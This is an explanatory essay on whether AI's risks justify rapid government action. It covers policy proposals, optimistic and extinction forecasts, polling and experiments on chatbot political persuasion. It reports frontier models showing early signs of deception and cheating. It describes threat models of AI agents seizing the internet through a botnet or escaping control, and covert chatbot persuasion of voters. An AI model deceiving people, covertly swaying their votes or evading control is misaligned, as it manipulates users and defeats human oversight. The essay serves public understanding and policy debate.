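# Do AI's threats to democracy and humanity justify rapid government action?

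## What is being claimed, and what would rapid government action mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people long thought required a human mind, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. Since 2023, scientists, politicians and the heads of AI companies have argued over how dangerous it is and how quickly governments should restrict it. The danger account is the view that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody restrains it. The transformation account is the view that AI will bring large gains in prosperity, health and creativity if governments let it develop. Many people, including several who run AI companies, hold parts of both views.

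In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, a December 2025 op-ed for the Guardian, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called on Congress to address AI's threats to democracy, jobs and human control. He objected that a handful of billionaires, including Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and robotics "without any democratic input or oversight". He cited his own report from the month before, which estimated that the two technologies could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 64% of accountants and 89% of fast-food workers. He feared that surveillance would threaten democracy, and cited a prediction by Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, that citizens would behave well because someone would always be recording them. Sanders also worried that leaders with robot soldiers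 would go to war more readily. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans, who might then lose control of the planet.

Sanders put nearly all of this as questions. Set out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI will transform work, politics, war and private life on a scale without precedent.
2. A few very rich people are steering that transformation, and no democratic body oversees them.
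3. On its present course it may destroy millions of livelihoods, let its owners watch everyone, and in the end take control away from humans altogether.
4. Congress, the press and the public are paying far too little attention.
5. Therefore Congress must act now.

The last line needs more support than it first appears to. A list of urgent open questions is a good reason for hearings and investigations, but a weaker reason for any particular law. Sanders named no law, though he promised recommendations soon. His later proposals were much stricter, while the threats he cited stayed nearly the same. By April 2026, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he was using the same worries to support a halt to building new data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. By September he wanted a permanent ban on the most advanced systems. If the same fears can support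 an inquiry, a building freeze and a ban, we can't tell from the fears alone which response is right.

### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot. In March 2023 the frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which mostly answered questions. The frontier models of late 2026 work as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

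Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks, but American documents may use the term differently. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so a federal text on super intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot. The ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the same month would also cover any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Such a system could be banned even if it were worse than people at many other tasks.

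An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not qualify, because the survivors could recover. Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, and it can vary in severity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a loss of control of middling severity, but not an existential one, because the world could recover.

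Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. AI researchers come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and keep what works. As models take over those steps, each generation helps produce the next one sooner. Amodei wrote that this had been the main reason AI had progressed much faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

In the usual argument for extinction risk, AI speeds up its own development, reaches superintelligence before anyone knows how to steer it, and permanently escapes human control. Any of these steps might not happen, since progress could level off or a superintelligent system could stay obedient. The threats to democracy don't depend on these steps. A government could use existing models to sift through its citizens' messages, and those models would be doing exactly what their owners wanted. A law that stopped superintelligence would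 not stop that surveillance, which is a problem for anyone who, like Sanders, uses both dangers to justify a single demand.

### Five claims in one

"The threats justify rapid action" sounds like a single claim. It rests on five:

1. The harm would be grave.
2. It is likely enough to act on.
3. Waiting would forfeit the chance to prevent it.
4. The proposed action would reduce it.
5. The cost of that action is acceptable.

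What counts as "likely enough" depends on how grave the harm is. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash would ground an airline, while the same chance of a late flight would be acceptable. The claim about waiting matters because governments mostly regulate after the damage shows, which works tolerably well for most products. The two main reasons to think AI is different are recursive self-improvement, which would shorten the time for a response, and the risk of an existential catastrophe, which would leave nobody able to respond.

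Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and everyone agrees that a burst would kill thousands. A resident can take that danger seriously and still oppose emptying the reservoir this week, because the engineers find the dam sound, because a survey next month would reveal any cracks in time to drain the reservoir, because draining it quickly would weaken the wall, or because the town has no other drinking water. Each of these is an objection to a different claim.

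Two public documents from 2023 differ in this way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. Those who signed agreed that the harm would be grave and is likely enough to deserve attention. The statement leaves open what anyone should do, how soon, and what they should be willing to sacrifice, which probably made it easier for so many rivals to sign.

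The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from two months earlier, went all the way to a conclusion. They asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the labs would not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter has something on each of the remaining claims:

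- On waiting, the signatories wrote that labs were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control.
- On whether a pause would help, they proposed that labs and outside experts spend the months writing shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.
- On cost, they said that the rest of AI development could carry on. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay there.

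More than 1,100 people had signed within days, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The count later passed 31,000, but no government imposed the moratorium.

Amodei signed the extinction statement, yet he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because he saw little use for the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a meaningful degree, so he compared studying their safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he had come to favor slowing down, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development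 "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He runs a company that sells frontier models, so he is an interested party in judging the harm a stop would do, but his position is consistent.

### From disclosure to treaty

"Government action" covers a wide range. From mildest to strictest, the main kinds are these:

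1. Disclosure duties: developers must publish their safety procedures and the tests they run.
2. Incident reporting: developers must promptly tell the authorities when a model does something dangerous.
3. Independent audits: outside specialists test the models and check that a company keeps its own safety rules.
4. Licences before release: a regulator must approve a model before the company may offer it to anyone.
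5. Pacing: development goes on, and a rule or agreement limits how fast capabilities may rise.
6. A moratorium: the law stops an activity temporarily, until stated conditions hold.
7. A permanent ban: the law forbids a class of system for good.
8. A treaty: states bind one another to some of these measures and check that the others comply.

The treaty comes last because it is the hardest to get, though its terms could be quite mild. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives Amodei's ranking of what rival powers might sign. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He likened the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

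The names of these measures can mislead. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" that could end once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. That makes it a moratorium with demanding conditions. Measures also differ in what they stop. Sanders's data-center freeze would halt construction but leave companies free to train new models in their existing buildings. The 2023 letter targeted training. A typical licence governs release, but a model can do harm inside a company before it is released.

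Evidence that justifies a measure near the top of the list may be far too weak to justify one near the bottom. A disclosure duty means some paperwork for developers and perhaps some embarrassment, so a modest chance of serious harm is enough to support it. A permanent ban gives up whatever good the forbidden systems would have done, so its defenders need a stronger case that the danger is probable. They also need reasons to think the law would prevent such systems from being built anywhere, since a ban in one country might only move the work abroad.

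Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) matches measures to evidence in this way. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have missed them, so disclosure was the right thing to ask for. Once it was clear that models could threaten computer security on a national scale, he moved down the list to compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release, modelled on aviation safety. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but does not want them yet. The weak point of this step-by-step approach is that it works only if each danger gives some warning before it becomes unmanageable.

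### Fast action and strict action

Speed is how soon a measure takes effect, and strictness is how much it forbids. The two often don't go together. A legislature can pass a disclosure law fairly quickly, because companies mainly have to provide documents. To enact a ban, it has to define what is forbidden, give someone the power to find it, and overcome opposition from everyone who has invested in it. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, needed only an executive order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, while the Sanders-Casar ban was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Fortune reported. Mild measures can be slow too. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted auditing, liability for harm and new regulators as well as a pause, but California didn't pass SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, until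 2025.

A government can also move fast to make strict action possible later. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a statement saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). To have that option, a government needs inspectors who know what is happening inside the companies and legal powers that are ready to use. Someone who doubts that the danger is near could support these preparations and still oppose a pause today.

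Public demands have grown stricter since 2023, though unevenly and mostly in 2026. The argument began with the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May. In December 2025, shortly after Sanders's first op-ed, Trump issued an order urging Congress to ban state regulation of AI, The Independent reported. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-center moratorium in March 2026, according to Common Dreams. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause (Berkemeyer, *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies ‘Pause AI Development’ ‘In The Interest Of Humanity’*). Early in September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders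 of four of the largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. The Sanders-Casar bill followed on the 23rd, and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on the 29th. In November, Amodei published an outline of a law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

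## Who says AI will transform life for the better, and who says it could end it?

Amodei, who also warns of AI's dangers, gave one of the most detailed accounts of its benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what the world might look like "if everything goes right". He defined powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer.

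His main prediction is that biology would advance as far in the 5 to 10 years after that as human scientists would otherwise take it in 50 to 100. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could speed these discoveries up tenfold, because the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also often come later than they could have; scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He is open to an even larger speed-up, but very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments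 must wait for others.

If Amodei is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, he would expect all this between 2031 and 2036. He admits he had no rigorous method for making the list. The tenfold figure is his guess, and most of the medical forecast depends on it.

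He is less sure about economics and politics. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario" and doesn't expect it by default. Like Sanders, he sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, gives nearer dates in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had already arrived. Systems that produce novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and robots that do useful tasks in the physical world perhaps in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Progress would compound as AI speeds up AI research, robots build more robots, and the price of intelligence falls toward the price of electricity. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he expects the world to get rich fast enough to consider policies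 it could never afford before. His plan begins with solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want over the long term, but he doesn't explain how to solve it.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no limit. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. He expects AI to save lives as a "universal problem solver", though he gives no dates, and argues that slowing it would cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He also names the precautionary principle as an enemy. Under that principle, serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm.

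Anyone who wants a pause should answer the point about lost lives, because if a cure arrives five years late, people die who would have lived. But this is a reason not to slow down only if AI saves more lives than it takes, which Andreessen assumes. He mentions existential risk only as one of the slogans of a "demoralization campaign".

### The case that it could end everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the bluntest warning in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that nothing in physics prevents machines from becoming smarter than humans, and that companies could get there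 quickly by automating AI research. They say developers don't understand what they are building and liken the work to alchemy, according to Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). They conclude that losing control is the default result, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist, and that somebody had to say what was happening.

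Far more people could sign the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which asks only for a conditional prohibition. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names at the launch, among them Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the Future of Life Institute's tally later passed 134,000. The signatories don't all want the same thing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who see no need for superintelligence at all. On the same page, Bengio writes about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement is a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Several signatories also want AI tools for medicine,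 so they accept much of the case that AI will transform life for the better.

Bengio has lately become both more worried and more hopeful. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) describes three possible catastrophes: weak actors could use AI to cause destructive chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and rogue AIs could escape control. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception and cheating.

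Yet in January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", because his research pointed to a technical fix. The design, called Scientist AI, starts from a system built to make honest predictions. He now thinks developers could turn that system into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In an April interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he called it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. Critics reply that the design may prove less solid in practice, or arrive too late to matter. Bengio's hope is compatible with the book's warning, since Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about current techniques and he proposes a different one.

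### One forecast behind both accounts

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), reused his 2024 definition of powerful AI almost word for word, this time to describe what might go wrong. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser would worry about:

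- The newcomers might be hostile and able to dominate the world.
- Terrorists might use them to kill on a much larger scale.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might put masses of people out of work or concentrate wealth, even while behaving peacefully.
- The sheer speed of change might destabilize society in ways nobody foresaw.

The same essay contains much of the optimistic case. Amodei thinks the economy might grow by 10–20% a year, but also that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He rejects the view that AI will inevitably turn on humanity, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He also called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but had softened that position by September.

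Amodei predicts cures if powerful AI arrives and everything goes right, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if someone builds superintelligence with current methods. Because both forecasts are conditional, both could be correct. The two sides disagree about how likely things are to go right and whether extra time would help. Someone who expects AI to stall soon, or to spread slowly like earlier technologies, has reason to doubt both the cures and the extinction.

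### The charge of hype

Some critics dismiss both accounts as salesmanship. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender urged readers to focus on AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe the criticism that talk of speculative future abilities draws attention away from the harms AI does now and suits technology companies. It presumably suits them because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds very valuable.

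The optimists' texts attract the same suspicion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as "hustles" or "pitches", and sums up his essay as a claim that AI is all upside. This summary is unfair, because Altman predicts in the essay that whole classes of jobs will disappear and lists alignment as unsolved. Quartz reads Amodei's January warning as a way to position Anthropic as the only lab that worries publicly. He does profit from that reputation, but Hinton and Yudkowsky give similar or more dire warnings with no frontier model to sell, so commercial interest can't explain all the warnings about AI.

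Progress in 2026 has undercut the critics' doubts about what AI could do. In January Amodei could say only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. By December they had settled some of the most famous ones, so Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 has come true. But mathematics is an easy case, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a cancer drug needs years of trials in people. We also can't infer from a system's skill at mathematics whether a more capable one would obey its owners. The critics' complaint about attention still stands too, because legislators can neglect the people AI already harms even if AI is as powerful as its makers say.

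### What state officials emphasize

A capable AI tool can be of little benefit to some of its users. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes software for managing forests and wildfires that helps people survey large areas but offers little to field workers who already know the ground. To learn which benefits and risks American state officials have in mind, the team identified 31 states with committees to study AI and analyzed the reports that 18 of them had published. They compared the risks in those reports with a catalogue drawn from academic research.

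The reports acknowledged both benefits and risks but stressed the benefits across sectors. They discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and usually one at a time. They often left out what researchers call socio-technical concerns, which are harms that arise from how a system interacts with a particular workplace, culture or group of people. The difference is probably partly because the researchers specialize in how technology affects people, while a committee with little technical expertise has to recommend something.

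Migineishvili and colleagues also draw on legal scholarship that criticizes a common style of regulation, in which officials list a technology's risks in advance and try to reduce them. Officials may assume that everyone will adopt the technology anyway, and so ask how a school or hospital should use AI without asking whether it should. They can also easily overlook harms that are hard to measure or that fall on marginalized groups. Amodei makes a similar but broader assumption when he writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether anyone builds it as the decisive question.

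### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge in 2024 in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

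If stories about AI causing extinction distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall among people who read the stories. The table shows the change in ratings relative to the control group. The last column shows whether the result stayed statistically significant (a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold) after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
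|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no (0.051) |
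| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were likelier than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. This is decent evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. It doesn't settle the dispute with Bender and Hanna, though, because participants could raise one rating without lowering another, while legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space. Participants also saw only five headlines, which is very little compared with years of coverage.

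Warning people about extinction may be a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want more public engagement with AI policy, report that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilization. They blame people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth, among other things. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

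### What Americans tell pollsters

Migineishvili and colleagues note that surveys in the United States and abroad consistently find most people more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on daily life. Support for particular rules is harder to gauge. In the Future of Life Institute's poll for the superintelligence statement, 73% of Americans backed robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5%, including people with no opinion and people who only want some rules. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for the statement and is still a clear majority, though it comes from an organization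 campaigning for that result.

The Future of Life Institute polled again in February 2026 for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), showing 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten favored human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Their choices show which way people lean, but not how much growth or medical progress they would give up, or whether the issue would change their vote.

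Public anger can also focus on something that has little to do with the gravest dangers. Amodei complained in January that much of the backlash concerned data centers' water use, which he considers insignificant, and that banning data centers would not address the real problems. Altman estimates that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Both men run companies that need data centers, and the small amount used per query doesn't measure how much one very large data center takes from a town's supply.

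## Can AI change how people vote?

Sanders's main fear for democracy was surveillance, but AI could also damage it more directly, by changing how people vote. Someone who wanted to use it that way has three main methods:

1. Fabricated images and audio. A campaign or a prankster uses AI to make a recording of something that never happened, then buys advertising for it or posts it where others will share it. Some viewers believe it. Others know it is fake but still come away with a worse impression of the candidate.
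2. Persuasive chatbots. A voter talks with a chatbot that somebody has instructed to favor one side. The chatbot learns what the voter thinks, answers objections and supplies arguments until the voter's opinion shifts.
3. Swarms of fake accounts. An operator runs a large number of AI agents on social media, each with its own invented personality. The agents post, see which messages catch on and adjust. Real users take the result for a popular opinion, and some of them adopt it or stop voicing their own.

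The evidence is best for chatbots, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk with one and measure what changes.

### What happens when a chatbot argues politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes a study in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, ratings moved 9.4 points further among people who talked to the chatbots than in the control group. A conversation also changed views 41–52% more than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model.

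The chatbots persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about AI exploiting each voter's psychology.

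The team also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through any AI company's safeguards.

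The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot using every technique at once would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average. But lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, senior author David Rand said that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones.

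In a Nature paper published the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. Cornell's account, Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), puts the second figure at 1.5. These shifts in how people rate a candidate are small, but the larger one is about four times the effect of the traditional ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

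In Canada and Poland in 2025, the same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points. When the team stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

People can warm to a candidate without deciding to vote for them. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot changes how people feel about the opposing candidate but not about their own. Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

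Experiments in 2026 have confirmed that AI is persuasive once people are talking to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven frontier models and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It also beat debaters who had since been coached, and lost that advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

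AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathized with the cause. This suggests that a campaign might gain more by using AI to turn out supporters than to convert opponents, though signing a petition is much easier than voting.

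### Why the effect shrinks outside a survey

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. They built a platform resembling ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, let them use it normally for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

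The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a statistically significant effect, but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

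One reason is that the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never came across it, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Real elections may offer even fewer openings. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026, and that people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Because voters are hard to reach, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, though they expected the risk to grow with use.

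Exposure explains only part of the difference, because even users who heard the hidden arguments were persuaded much less than those who had the open conversation. A passing mention in a chat about household budgets gets less attention than a full discussion. The hidden arguments typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side. If both parties run equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 British experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with debaters and other human persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team contacted people again five to ten months later. Repeated messages might add up, but this is hard to test. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) calculated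 that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect such a build-up from partisan media. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign of a build-up over their eight weeks.

### From a conversation to a vote share

We can estimate the effect on an election by multiplying the share of voters who have the conversation, the share of them who switch sides, and the share of those switches that last until election day.

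Suppose 4 million people vote in a state, and a campaign gets 2% of them, or 80,000, to talk with its chatbot a month beforehand. If one in 25 switches to its candidate, that makes 3,200 people. If a third of the effect lasts, the campaign gains about 1,070 votes:

0.02 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.00027, or about 0.03% of the vote.

Each switch also takes a vote away from the opponent, so the candidate's lead grows by twice the number of switches, or about 2,130 votes. If the conversations had happened ten months before the election, only about a seventh of the effect might remain, leaving a gain of about 460 votes.

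Now suppose that half of the state's voters use the same chatbot, and the company behind it secretly favors one candidate. If we take the 1-point effect from the field experiment at face value, the candidate gains half a percentage point, or 20,000 votes. We don't need to allow for fading, because the persuasion continues until election day. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and 20,000 votes is probably too high, because Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic on which people's views should be easy to move. They would expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But their chatbot's instructions were deliberately mild, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

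The second method gains far more votes than the first, even though it affects each person much less. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that a message's impact depends on both how many people it reaches and how much it persuades each of them. A campaign has to find voters who are willing to talk politics with its chatbot, whereas a large AI company already has the users.

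A company that uses its chatbot to sway voters also risks losing users. In the field experiment, users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that tried harder to sway users would presumably annoy more of them.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This doesn't include the AI industry's own political spending. The total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle, partly because the 2024 total was so small, at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

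According to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, say many ads lack disclosure because of a patchwork of state laws.

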